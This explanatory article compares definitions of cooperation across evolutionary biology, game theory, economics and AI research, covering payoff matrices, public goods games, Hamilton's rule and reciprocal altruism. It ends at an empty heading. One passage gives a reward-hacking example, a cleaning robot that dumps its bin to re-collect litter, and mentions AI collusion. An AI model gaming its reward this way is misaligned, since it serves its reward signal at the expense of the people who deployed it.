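# Definitions of Cooperation in Evolutionary Biology, Economics and AI Research

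## Terms and example games needed to compare the definitions

The word "cooperation" has no single agreed meaning across evolutionary biology, game theory, economics and artificial intelligence research. In everyday speech it means working together or helping. Biologists have narrowed it to a kind of behaviour that natural selection favours, game theorists to a kind of game, experimental economists to a costly payment into a common pot, and AI researchers mostly to a gain that several agents make together. *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (2020), a Computing Community Consortium paper calling for research on the subject, states that cooperation "can mean many different things".

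Suppose two sellers in the same town both keep their prices high, each expecting the other to do the same. A biologist would ask whether each seller's restraint exists because it benefits the other, a game theorist whether the two can sign a contract that a court would enforce, and an AI researcher whether the pair benefits overall, so they may disagree about whether this is cooperation. The term does not always imply approval. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, treats collusion as "undesirable cooperation".

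### Four things the word can name

Some of the disagreement arises because people apply the word to different kinds of thing.

The word "cooperation" can refer to an act. In *Social semantics*, a review of terminology in evolutionary biology, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) define cooperation as a behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. For example, in cooperatively breeding species, some individuals help to rear offspring that are not their own.

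"Cooperation" can also name an outcome. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out cooperative AI as a research field. It suggests in a footnote that cooperation is a mutually beneficial set of actions, provided that the parties could have ended up with something worse. For example, an investor and an entrepreneur reach such an outcome when they share their private information and then start a business that neither would have risked on their own information alone.

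Game theorists call a game "cooperative" if the players can make binding agreements, so the word describes the rules rather than the players' conduct. Two firms negotiating an enforceable contract for a joint venture are playing a cooperative game even if the talks are bitter and fail. The Prisoner's Dilemma is probably the best-known model of cooperation in any field, but it is a non-cooperative game in this sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes clear in its account of the game's origins.

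Finally, cooperation can be a capacity of an agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course *What is Cooperative AI?* describes the field's aim as improving the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. A self-driving car that can recognise when another driver needs to cross several lanes, and can signal that it will make room, has such a capacity even when the road is empty.

A cooperative act can fail to produce a cooperative outcome, as when someone helps a partner who then cheats. Two skilled negotiators can be capable of cooperating and never do so. A claim that an AI system "cooperates" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies whether it refers to the system's actions, their outcome or the system's abilities.

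### Payoffs: fitness, utility and reward

All of these fields describe interactions using payoffs, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for one party. Their payoff tables look alike, but the payoffs measure different things in different fields.

In biology the number stands for reproductive success. West and colleagues count benefits and costs in lifetime direct fitness, the effect of a behaviour on an individual's own offspring over its whole life. They count how many offspring survive to adulthood in absolute terms, not only relative to the neighbours the individual interacts with. Economists use money or utility, a number that represents what a person prefers. In machine learning the number is reward, a signal that a designer programs and the system is trained to collect. Dafoe and colleagues list payoffs, values, goals, desires, utility function and reward function as names for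 an agent's preferences. Treating these terms together is convenient for a field that borrows from all the others, but it hides differences between them that matter later.

Fitness and utility can move in opposite directions. A couple who decide not to have children may be happier for it, but their direct fitness is zero. Utility also has no natural unit. If a person prefers tea to coffee, we can represent that preference with utilities of 2 and 1, or equally well with 200 and 1. People's choices between gambles give information about the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities, but the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, and one person's choices don't determine how their unit compares with someone else's. Offspring provide a common unit, which is one reason adding fitness across individuals seems less troublesome in biology.

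Reward has a definite size only because someone chose how to define it, and they can choose badly. Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each piece of litter it picks up. The robot can collect more reward by emptying its bin onto the floor and starting again, which doesn't help its owner. Dafoe and colleagues note that learning algorithms have a well-documented tendency to find unwanted solutions like this. Two machines can therefore raise their joint reward without benefiting the people who deployed them.

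### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Nash equilibrium

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells, police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each a deal for confessing. To stay silent is to cooperate (with the accomplice, not the prosecutor) and to confess is to defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Row's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

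| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for Row in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column. Both therefore defect and receive 1 each, although they would have received 3 each if both had cooperated. The argument depends only on the ranking of the four payoffs. It does not compare one player's payoffs with the other's, and each player needs to know only their own.

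Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. A player who switches to cooperation from (1,1) drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. The two outcomes with a single cooperator are not equilibria either, because that player can move from 0 to 1 by defecting.

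The table fits two meanings of "cooperate", both of which appear in the literature. Cooperation can mean an outcome, in which case the players' problem is to secure a common good, and what matters is whether they reach (3,3) in the top-left cell. It can also mean an act, in which a player chooses altruism over selfishness. If the other player cooperates, switching from defection to cooperation lowers the player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3. If the other player defects, it lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4.

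The Stag Hunt has a different structure. Neither player is tempted to betray a partner, but doubt about what the partner will do can prevent cooperation. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, two hunters who both go after a stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes after hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −1.2. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, the average payoff from hunting stag is p − 1.2(1 − p), which is above 0 only when p exceeds about 55%. A believable announcement can be enough to solve this problem. It doesn't help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who believes the announcement still does better by defecting. Players in that game need a way to commit themselves, such as a credible promise to cooperate if and only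 if the other does.

### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the same conflict to larger groups. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to pay into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they paid. The usual laboratory version has four players and a multiplier of 2. *Neural traits characterize unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators, and noncooperators in group‐based cooperation* describes 2 as the most classical and widely used multiplier.

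Suppose that each player starts with 20 tokens. Following the formula in *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, a player who contributes c tokens earns

20 − c + (2 × G) / 4,

where G is the total that all four contribute, the player's own c included. If everyone gives either everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

| Other players who give 20 | Payoff from giving 20 | Payoff from keeping 20 |
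|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 |

Keeping the tokens earns a player 10 more whatever the others do, so it dominates, and the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Yet each player ends up with 40 if all four contribute and 20 if none do. *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes the same trade-off in a version played in pence, where each penny contributed costs the contributor half a penny on balance but pays out two pennies to the group. After subtracting the penny contributed, the group gains one penny.

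The game is a dilemma only if the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players. At 1 or less, the group gains nothing from contributions. At the number of players or more, contributors get back at least what they gave. *Positive interactions may decrease cooperation in social dilemma experiments* describes a treatment in which the multiplier alternated between 2 and 6. When it was 6, each token returned 1.5 tokens to its contributor, so a purely selfish player would have contributed everything. Such a contribution counts as cooperation only if the definition doesn't require a sacrifice.

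The game also makes cooperation a matter of degree. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* measured cooperation as the amount a participant contributed out of $0.40, in two-cent steps. This measure again uses the act sense of cooperation, so a participant who contributes all 40 cents in a group of free-riders gets the maximum score, even though they end up with only 20 cents.

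### Pareto improvement and joint welfare

There are two common ways to judge whether a group has done better. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Joint welfare is a single score for how well the parties do together, often the sum of their payoffs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a move from (1,1) to (3,3) is an improvement by both measures, because both players gain and the sum of payoffs rises from 2 to 6. A move from (3,3) to (7,0) raises the sum from 6 to 7 but is not a Pareto improvement, because one player's payoff falls from 3 to 0. Every Pareto improvement raises the sum, but a change that raises the sum can leave a player worse off.

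The second move is plausible. If the 5 in the table above is replaced with a 7, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma because the order of the payoffs has not changed, but the highest total payoff now comes when one player exploits the other. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 per round, compared with 3 from steady mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some authors exclude such cases by requiring the payoff for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the payoffs to the exploiter and the exploited. The original payoffs meet this condition because 3 is more than 2.5, the average of 5 and 0.

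Adding payoffs also assumes that they share a unit. If the second player's payoffs are utilities, we can multiply them all by three without changing that player's preferences. The move from (3,3) to (7,0) then becomes a move from (3,9) to (7,0), and the sum falls from 12 to 7 instead of rising from 6 to 7. The Pareto test gives the same answer in either unit, which is a reason to prefer it where payoffs are utilities. Its drawback is that a change fails if it leaves even one player slightly worse off. An intermediate standard, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. If the payoffs were dollars, the player with 7 could give the other player 3.5, leaving both above 3, so the move would pass even if no money were actually transferred.

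Whether a change is a Pareto improvement or raises joint welfare depends on whose payoffs are counted. If the bank that the two robbers robbed gets a payoff of 5 when both confess and 0 when neither does, then moving from mutual confession to mutual silence changes the payoffs from (1,1,5) to (3,3,0). This is a Pareto improvement for the robbers and raises their joint welfare. When the bank is counted too, the change is not a Pareto improvement and does not raise joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues accordingly describe the problem of improving joint welfare as well defined for a given situation and set of agents, and they use the term "cooperating set" for those who take part in an arrangement, as opposed to everyone it affects.

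### Common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict

Games also differ in how closely the players' interests align. In a common-interest game, whatever raises one player's payoff raises the others'. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a pure-conflict game, whatever one player gains, another loses.

The card game Hanabi, in which all players share one score, is a common-interest game, and chess is a pure-conflict game. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game are mixed-motive games, in which everyone prefers general cooperation to general defection, but each player would most like to defect while the others cooperate. Cooperation is possible in all but the pure-conflict games, which are rarer than one might expect from well-known examples like chess and poker. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two moves each and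 rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority of them contain some common interest. With three or more players, pure conflict between every pair is mathematically impossible, and at least two players will typically have a reason to cooperate, even if only against a third.

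## How evolutionary biology defines cooperation

Natural selection favours traits that increase their bearers' reproduction, so biologists need to explain why an organism would help another when doing so lowers its own chances of reproducing. A worker honeybee rears the queen's offspring and usually leaves none of her own. A bird that calls out when it sees a hawk may draw the hawk towards itself. Evolutionary biologists developed their definition of cooperation while working on cases like these. The definition depends on both whom a behaviour helps and why the behaviour persists.

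### The problem as Hamilton posed it

Until the 1960s, almost every mathematical model of natural selection ruled out such behaviour. William Hamilton, then a student in London, set out to change this. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, observed that in the existing models no trait could evolve if it put its bearers at a disadvantage on average. If those models were complete, animals would do nothing more social than mate and care for their young. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, recounts that Ronald Fisher, a founder of the mathematical theory, had noticed in 1930 that animals can affect their relatives' reproduction, but expected such effects to be mostly unimportant.

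Hamilton started from parental care. A parent gives its young food and effort that it could have used for its own survival, and selection favours this because each offspring has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of any given gene in the parent. A full sibling has the same chance, while a half-sibling or grandchild has a one-quarter chance. A gene that causes its bearer to help a sibling can therefore spread in much the same way as a gene for parental care.

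Hamilton used a bird's alarm call as one of his examples. Calling probably makes the bird slightly more noticeable to the predator, but it reduces the danger to an unsuspecting neighbour by much more than it increases the caller's. Hamilton wanted to know how much larger the neighbour's gain had to be than the caller's loss before selection would favour the call.

### Four kinds of social behaviour

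Biologists call a behaviour social if it affects the fitness of both the individual that performs it (the actor) and another individual (the recipient). Each effect can be positive or negative, which gives four possibilities:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

The table is based on a diagram in Hamilton's 1964 paper, which named only altruistic and selfish behaviour. Hamilton marked the case where everyone gains as "selected" and the case where everyone loses as "counter-selected", and concentrated on the other two because it was less obvious how selection would act on them. He added the term "spite" in 1970. West and colleagues proposed "mutual benefit" in 2007 because biologists were already using the alternatives, "cooperation" and "mutualism", for other things.

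The entries refer to lifetime direct fitness. Suppose a young bird spends a year helping at another pair's nest and so raises one fewer offspring that year. If the larger group that results allows it to raise two more offspring later, its lifetime total rises by one and the help is mutually beneficial, although an observer who watched for a single season would have recorded a cost. The entries also refer to absolute numbers of offspring. If an act gives the actor one extra offspring and each of its neighbours two, the actor gains less than its neighbours but still gains, so the act is not altruistic in Hamilton's sense. Some theorists compare actors only with the rest of their group and call such an act "weakly altruistic".

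The classification is harder to apply when a population cannot grow. Every additional survivor then takes another's place, so an act that helps some individuals must harm others to the same extent. In *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, Krupp separates an act's primary effects, on the actor and the individuals it interacts with, from the secondary effects that follow when surplus offspring compete for places. If an actor gives up one offspring and the recipient gains three, the two surplus offspring displace two others somewhere in the population. Krupp would still call the act altruistic, because he classifies acts by their primary effects alone.

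Krupp illustrates the point with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which releases molecules that gather iron for its neighbours and toxins that harm them. If producing each of these lowers the bacterium's own fitness, releasing the first is altruistic and releasing the second is spiteful. In a population of fixed size, both behaviours benefit some individuals and harm others, so a biologist who added up every effect could not tell them apart. Krupp argues that the primary effects show what an adaptation is for, because its success depends on how well the actor's behaviour fits the response of the individuals it interacts with. On his account, a behaviour can therefore be altruistic or mutually beneficial even if it harms outsiders.

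### A benefit that explains the behaviour

Biologists have disagreed about which parts of the table to call cooperation. Some reserve the word for behaviour that benefits both sides. West and colleagues object that this conflicts with the established term "cooperative breeding", which field biologists apply to a species before they know whether its helpers gain or lose direct fitness. Others count any behaviour that benefits a recipient, a definition that West and colleagues trace to Sachs and colleagues' review *The evolution of cooperation* (2004). That definition includes altruism and mutual benefit, but also behaviour that benefits others only incidentally, such as an elephant producing dung that beetles use.

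West and colleagues' definition of cooperation requires that a behaviour benefits another individual and that selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition excludes cases such as an elephant producing dung that a dung beetle then uses. The elephant benefits by getting rid of waste, and selection would favour its behaviour just as strongly if there were no dung beetles, so what the beetle receives is a by-product benefit.

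Their other example involves two species of bacteria, A and B, that feed on each other's waste. Both gain, but neither is cooperating if it is only disposing of what it can't use. Now suppose that some cells of species A evolve to produce more waste. Species B then grows better and produces more waste of its own, which benefits the cells of species A. If the higher output persists because of this benefit, West and colleagues count it as cooperation. With invented numbers, a cell of species A might have one fewer offspring because it makes the extra waste, but two more because of the food it gets in return. Selection would favour the higher output where species B is present and eliminate it elsewhere.

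All altruistic behaviour that selection favours passes this test. Altruistic behaviour leaves the altruist with fewer offspring of its own, so it can spread only through its effect on recipients. Mutually beneficial behaviour passes only in some cases. The phrase "at least partly" is needed because the bacteria in the second scenario are still getting rid of waste, and the benefit to species B explains only the increase.

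The word "because" in the definition refers to natural selection, not to motives or to whatever triggers the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that biologists measure altruism by its effect on expected numbers of offspring and do not require a conscious intention to help, so a bacterium can be an altruist. Black-headed gulls remove broken eggshells from their nests, and the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they are more likely to remove an object if it is very light, has frilly edges and is white or egg-coloured. These findings describe what triggers the behaviour. The behaviour persists because predators are less likely to find a brood without eggshells around it, and West and colleagues' second condition requires this kind of explanation.

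A common textbook definition of an adaptation requires a trait to have arisen through selection for its current role. For cooperation, West and colleagues consider only the selection that maintains a behaviour now, so a behaviour that began as a by-product can later become cooperation. They admit that it may be hard to determine whether a particular mutually beneficial behaviour qualifies. To test this, a researcher could grow species A without species B for many generations and see whether A's output of waste fell, but an equivalent experiment isn't feasible with elephants.

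Biologists who study animal communication draw a similar distinction between signals and cues, which West and colleagues cite in support of their approach. A signal is an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. An alarm call that evolved because it makes other birds take cover is a signal. A cue is any feature of the world that an animal can use as a guide to what to do next. A mosquito that finds a sleeper by following exhaled carbon dioxide is using a cue, since people don't breathe out to attract mosquitoes. The mosquito gets information from the sleeper much as the beetle gets food from the elephant, and the effect on the other party doesn't explain the behaviour in either case.

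### Indirect fitness and Hamilton's rule

Biologists explain cooperation by showing that the actor gains through its own offspring (direct fitness) or through the offspring of relatives it has helped (indirect fitness). Direct benefits explain mutually beneficial cooperation and indirect benefits explain altruism, although a single act can bring both.

Hamilton's answer to his question about the alarm call is now known as Hamilton's rule. Selection favours an altruistic act when

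rb > c,

where b is the recipient's gain in offspring, c is the actor's lifetime loss, and r is their relatedness, which Hamilton took to be the expected fraction of genes that the recipient shares with the actor through recent common ancestry. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more, then r is 0.5, b is 3 and c is 1. The actor's direct fitness falls by 1, its indirect fitness rises by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the net effect is +0.5, so selection favours the act.

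We can check this by counting copies of the gene responsible, assuming that it is rare. The offspring that the actor gives up would have carried a copy with probability one half, so the expected loss is half a copy. The sibling carries the gene with probability one half and passes it to each offspring with probability one half, so each of the three additional offspring carries it with probability one quarter. The expected gain is therefore three quarters of a copy, which is more than the loss.

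With the same benefit and cost, the outcome changes for more distant relatives:

| Recipient | Relatedness (r) | rb − c when b = 3 and c = 1 | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 0.5 | +0.5 | more than 2 |
| Half-sibling | 0.25 | −0.25 | more than 4 |
| First cousin | 0.125 | −0.625 | more than 8 |
| Unrelated | 0 | −1 | no benefit is enough |

Hamilton illustrated the last column by saying that, in the world of his model, nobody would sacrifice their life for any single person, but everyone would do so to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins. In the model, selection also limits selfishness towards relatives. An animal that takes resources worth three offspring from a full sibling loses 1.5 in indirect fitness, so selection favours taking them only if the animal gains more than 1.5 offspring of its own as a result.

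Inclusive fitness is the total that selection tends to increase in Hamilton's model. Hamilton described taking an individual's own offspring, removing those that it owes to the help of others, adding back any that it lost because of others, and then adding its effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness. Suppose that a bird raises four young, one of which survived only because of a helper, and also enables its sister (relatedness 0.5) to raise two more than she otherwise would have. The bird's inclusive fitness is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The sister's other young are not included, though it is easy to count them by mistake.

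For the rule to favour helping, the help has to reach relatives more often than it would by chance. Animals can achieve this by recognising their kin. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, predicted that recognition would be best developed where mistakes are most likely. He drew on Tinbergen's experiments with herring gulls, which nest close together on the ground. The gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, when chicks have begun to wander. Among tropical terns, noddies nest in trees and never learn to recognise their young, whereas sooty terns nest on the ground and learn to do so within four days. These observations concern parents and offspring, but the same reasoning applies to other relatives. Hamilton also reported evidence that fitted less well, including emperor penguins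 that eagerly foster strange chicks after losing their own.

Animals can also help relatives without recognising them, by staying near their birthplace and helping whoever is close by. More rarely, a gene may produce both the helpful behaviour and a visible mark by which its carriers can find each other. Biologists call this a greenbeard effect, after a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers green beards.

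Staying close to relatives has a drawback, because surplus offspring may take the places of other relatives' young. Krupp's version of the rule allows for this. If r̄ is the actor's average relatedness to the individuals among whom the competition takes place, selection favours an act that helps a single recipient when

rb − c − r̄(b − c) > 0.

For the full siblings in the example, an average relatedness of 0.2 gives 1.5 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.1, so selection still favours helping, but only slightly. An average of 0.5 gives 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. In that case, the sibling's three offspring displace two others that were equally closely related to the actor, so the actor has in effect exchanged one offspring of its own for one of its sibling's. Whether selection favours helping therefore depends on how much more closely the actor is related to the recipient than to its competitors. Dividing the inequality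 by 1 − r̄ gives Hamilton's rule again, with (r − r̄)/(1 − r̄) in place of r.

### Direct fitness, enforcement and mutualism

Unrelated individuals can also cooperate if the actor has more offspring of its own as a result. Sometimes this happens because they have a shared interest. In many species that breed cooperatively, members of larger groups survive better or find more food, so an individual may gain by rearing others' young, which add to the group. This meets West and colleagues' definition, since the care benefits the young and the helper gains only because they survive.

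In other cases the gain depends on enforcement, meaning that others reward cooperators or punish cheaters. If an animal saves the equivalent of one offspring by withholding help but loses the equivalent of two when it is punished, helping is better for its direct fitness. West and colleagues list evidence of punishment in colonies of ants, bees, wasps and naked mole-rats, in cleaner fish, and between legumes and their associated bacteria. They also classify strong reciprocity, a human disposition to reward cooperators and punish people who break norms, as enforcement. Punishing is often a disadvantage to the punisher, so biologists also have to explain why selection favours it. Foster adds that if one animal helps only because another forces it to, the adaptation belongs to the enforcer, and he doubts that such help should count as an altruistic adaptation.

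West and colleagues reserve the term "mutualism" for cooperation between species. It differs from mutual benefit, which describes how a single behaviour affects its actor and its recipient. Mutualism involves at least one behaviour by each species, and each behaviour needs its own explanation. Kinship does not normally provide one, because members of different species do not share genes through recent ancestry. Darwin recognised, as *The evolution of cooperation* notes, that selection could not favour a trait in one species solely for the good of another. His account of nectar, which Foster quotes, relied on a return benefit to the plant. Insects more often visit the flowers that produce the most nectar, so those flowers are pollinated more often and the plants that bear them leave more descendants.

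### Reciprocal altruism

In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers proposed another route to cooperation between unrelated individuals. His model shows how selection can favour helping others who will help in return, and act against cheaters who take help and give none. He applied it to fish that clean parasites off other fish, to birds' warning calls, and to humans.

Suppose that giving help costs one offspring and receiving it is worth three. Two animals that each help the other once both finish two ahead. If they keep this up for five rounds, each gains ten. An animal that accepts help in the first round and never returns it gains three, and nothing more if its partner then stops helping. (Game theorists study such arrangements as repeated games.)

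Each act of help looks altruistic when considered alone, because it leaves the helper worse off at that moment. But the helper gains direct fitness over its lifetime, so reciprocal altruism counts as mutual benefit in Hamilton's table. Trivers had defined altruism differently, as behaviour that benefits an organism not closely related to the performer while being "apparently detrimental" to the performer's inclusive fitness. West and colleagues point out that selection could never favour such behaviour if the detriment were real and permanent, so the definition makes sense only if the detriment is short-term. Hamilton thought the idea was misnamed, and other biologists have used "reciprocity" or "reciprocal cooperation" instead.

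Reciprocal help is still cooperation when it is classed as mutual benefit rather than altruism. It benefits the recipient and persists because the recipient later repays it, so it meets both of West and colleagues' conditions. The classification does change what biologists have to explain, because they can account for reciprocity between unrelated partners but need relatedness to account for altruism in Hamilton's sense. For example, Hamilton explained warning cries by the benefit to relatives, while Trivers explained them by reciprocity. The same call would be altruism on Hamilton's account and mutual benefit on Trivers's.

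Reciprocity appears to be uncommon outside humans. Foster attributes this to the need to recognise other individuals and remember what they did. Vampire bats, which share blood with one another, are a possible example of reciprocity, but he notes that their sharing also benefits relatives and the group.

### Separating direct from indirect benefits in practice

Animals that have finished reproducing can no longer change their direct fitness, so any selection on their behaviour must act through its effects on others. This makes them an unusually clean test of such selection. Hamilton used a 1963 study by the biologist David Blest of moths, which included camouflaged species and bad-tasting species with warning colours. A predator that finds one camouflaged moth learns to spot others, so a moth that has finished breeding endangers its neighbours by staying alive. A predator that catches a bad-tasting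 moth learns to avoid others like it, so an old moth of these species protects its neighbours by surviving.

Blest found that the moths' lifespans after breeding differed in the expected direction. Some of the camouflaged moths behaved in ways that might be interpreted as destroying their own camouflage and using up their remaining energy in random flight. Hamilton cautioned that selection on life after breeding is generally weak. Biologists differ slightly on whether altruism must have a cost. Hamilton called such behaviour altruistic although it costs the actor no offspring, and Foster's version of the table allows altruism with a cost of zero, but West and colleagues describe altruism as costly.

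Workers in many species of bee and wasp can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, so a worker that refrains from laying gives up possible sons. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks studied the honeybee and nine species of wasp, comparing the percentage of workers that lay eggs with the relatedness among workers, which ranged from about 0.3 to about 0.7. Foster reproduces their results for colonies with a queen and for colonies that have lost her.

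While the queen is alive, workers can rear either her sons or other workers' sons. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, and her relatedness to another worker's son is half the average relatedness among workers. In the honeybee that average is 0.3, so a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is only 0.15, and workers remove each other's eggs. When the average is 0.7, her relatedness to another worker's son rises to 0.35, and workers tend to let such eggs develop. Where workers destroy each other's eggs, a worker gains little direct fitness by laying, so enforcement and relatedness together favour not laying.

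After the queen dies, the workers compete to lay eggs, but many refrain in species where relatedness is high. Hamilton's rule predicts this if restraint benefits the colony's other young. The result supports an indirect benefit, but it is a correlation across only ten species, several of them closely related to one another, and it does not measure how many offspring a restrained worker gave up or how many additional relatives survived.

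To divide the benefits of cooperative breeding into direct and indirect fitness, biologists have to compare the lifetime offspring of helpers with those of similar animals that did not help, count the additional young that survive because of the help, and establish how closely the helpers are related to those young. The lifetime comparison is especially difficult in birds and mammals because most helpers can breed later. Suppose a helper gives up one offspring this year and enables its parents to raise two more of its full siblings, which adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to its indirect fitness. If living in a larger group later brings it an average of 0.5 extra offspring, its direct fitness falls by 0.5 and the help is altruistic. If the later gain is 1.5, its direct fitness rises by 0.5 and the help is mutually beneficial. West and colleagues would call the help cooperation in either case, provided that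 selection favours it at least partly because it benefits the young.

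## The dispute in biology over altruism, reciprocity and group benefit

West and colleagues wrote *Social semantics* because they believed that many of biologists' apparent disagreements about evolution were really about words. David Sloan Wilson, a biologist whose terminology they had criticised, replied in the same journal in 2008, and their rejoinder appeared in the same issue. Much of the exchange is about whether to compare an individual with its own group or with the whole population. An animal that puts effort into providing something for its whole group may end up worse off than the rest of the group but better off than most of the population, and biologists have described such behaviour both as altruism and as self-interest.

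### The rival definitions of cooperation

Robert Trivers, in a 1985 book, used "cooperation" only for behaviour from which both sides gain, and Lehmann and Keller did the same in a 2006 review. *What is the problem of evolutionary altruism?*, a philosophical critique of the field's vocabulary, quotes their wording. Helping is cooperation if it goes with an increase in the helper's direct fitness, and altruism if it goes with a decrease. The table compares this definition with the broader one of Sachs and colleagues and with West and colleagues' selected-benefit definition:

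| Case | Mutual benefit only | Any benefit to a recipient | Benefit that selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker bee rears the queen's young and has none of her own | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bird helps at a nest and later has more young because its group is larger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An elephant's dung feeds a beetle | Yes | Yes | No |
| A larva's bad taste protects its siblings but does not save the larva | No | Yes | Yes |

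(The elephant counts under the first definition only if dropping dung is a form of "helping".)

Under the mutual-benefit definition, calling a behaviour cooperative means that the actor gains direct fitness and that relatedness isn't needed to explain the behaviour. This excludes the worker bee, which most people would consider a model cooperator. Sachs and colleagues' definition is much easier to apply, since an observer only has to establish that the recipient gains, but calling a behaviour cooperative then doesn't explain why it exists. The selected-benefit definition includes the bee and excludes the elephant, but applying it requires evidence about selection that is often hard to get.

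The larva example comes from Ronald Fisher, who assumed that a caterpillar dies once a predator has bitten it, even if the predator spits it out. If tasting bad does not itself harm the larva, its direct fitness neither rises nor falls, so Lehmann and Keller's scheme cannot classify the trait. *What is the problem of evolutionary altruism?* raises the same objection to West and colleagues' four-way table, which also has entries only for gains and losses. The objection does not apply to West and colleagues' definition of cooperation, because that definition sets no condition on what happens to the actor.

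The critique goes on to propose that biologists should instead call a trait altruistic if it needs "assortativity" to spread, meaning that its benefits must go disproportionately to others who carry it. The simplest model of selection can explain sharp teeth without this condition, because a single mutant with sharper teeth does better than its rivals. It cannot explain a trait that helps others but not its bearer, whether the trait is costly to the bearer or merely useless. On this view, the cost to the actor is a matter of degree.

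The term "reciprocal altruism" stayed in use after the definition behind it had changed. West and colleagues report that by 1985 Trivers had returned to Hamilton's practice of counting fitness effects over a lifetime, which made reciprocal help a form of cooperation, yet his book of that year also described two reciprocators as trading "altruistic acts". They suspect that the term contributed to the common belief that kinship and reciprocity are the two leading explanations of altruism. They classify reciprocity as one of many ways an actor can gain direct fitness, alongside punishment, policing and reputation.

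### Weak altruism

In the 1970s Wilson began to model populations whose members interact in small groups for part of their lives and then mix. He and others working on these models called a behaviour "weakly altruistic" if it lowers the actor's fitness relative to the other members of its group. For example, a bacterium that releases iron-gathering molecules uses energy to make them, but its neighbours benefit from the iron as much as it does, so its fitness is lower than theirs.

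West and colleagues object that an individual can gain fitness while falling behind its neighbours. In their example, each member of a group of two starts with a fitness of 1. A cooperator gives up x of its fitness to produce a benefit of 3x, which the pair shares equally, so each receives 3x/2. The last column sets x at 0.2.

| Actor | Partner | Actor's fitness | With x = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
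| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 + 2x | 1.4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1 + 3x/2 | 1.3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 1 + x/2 | 1.1 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1.0 |

A lone cooperator ends up with 1.1 and its partner with 1.3. The act is weakly altruistic because the cooperator gets less than its partner. But the cooperator would have had only 1.0 if it had defected. When the partner cooperates, cooperating yields 1.4 and defecting yields 1.3. The act therefore raises the actor's direct fitness whatever the partner does, which makes it mutual benefit in Hamilton's table. The example is a two-player public goods game with a multiplier of 3, which is too high for the game to be a dilemma.

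If the cooperator instead produces a benefit of only 1.5x, each of the two receives 3x/4. A lone cooperator then ends up with 1 − x/4, or 0.95, and would have done better to defect. Like the first act, this one is weakly altruistic, but it is also altruistic in Hamilton's sense. West and colleagues object to the term "weak altruism" mainly because it covers both the first act, which spreads through the actor's own gain, and this one, which cannot.

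Their first example also does not fit easily with their own definition of cooperation. A lone cooperator gains x/2 from its own half of the benefit, and would gain just as much if the other half were wasted. So when partners meet at random, the benefit to the partner does not help explain why the behaviour spreads, and on a strict reading that benefit is a by-product, like the beetle's meal. West and colleagues nevertheless call the individuals in their table cooperators.

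### Strong reciprocity and altruistic punishment

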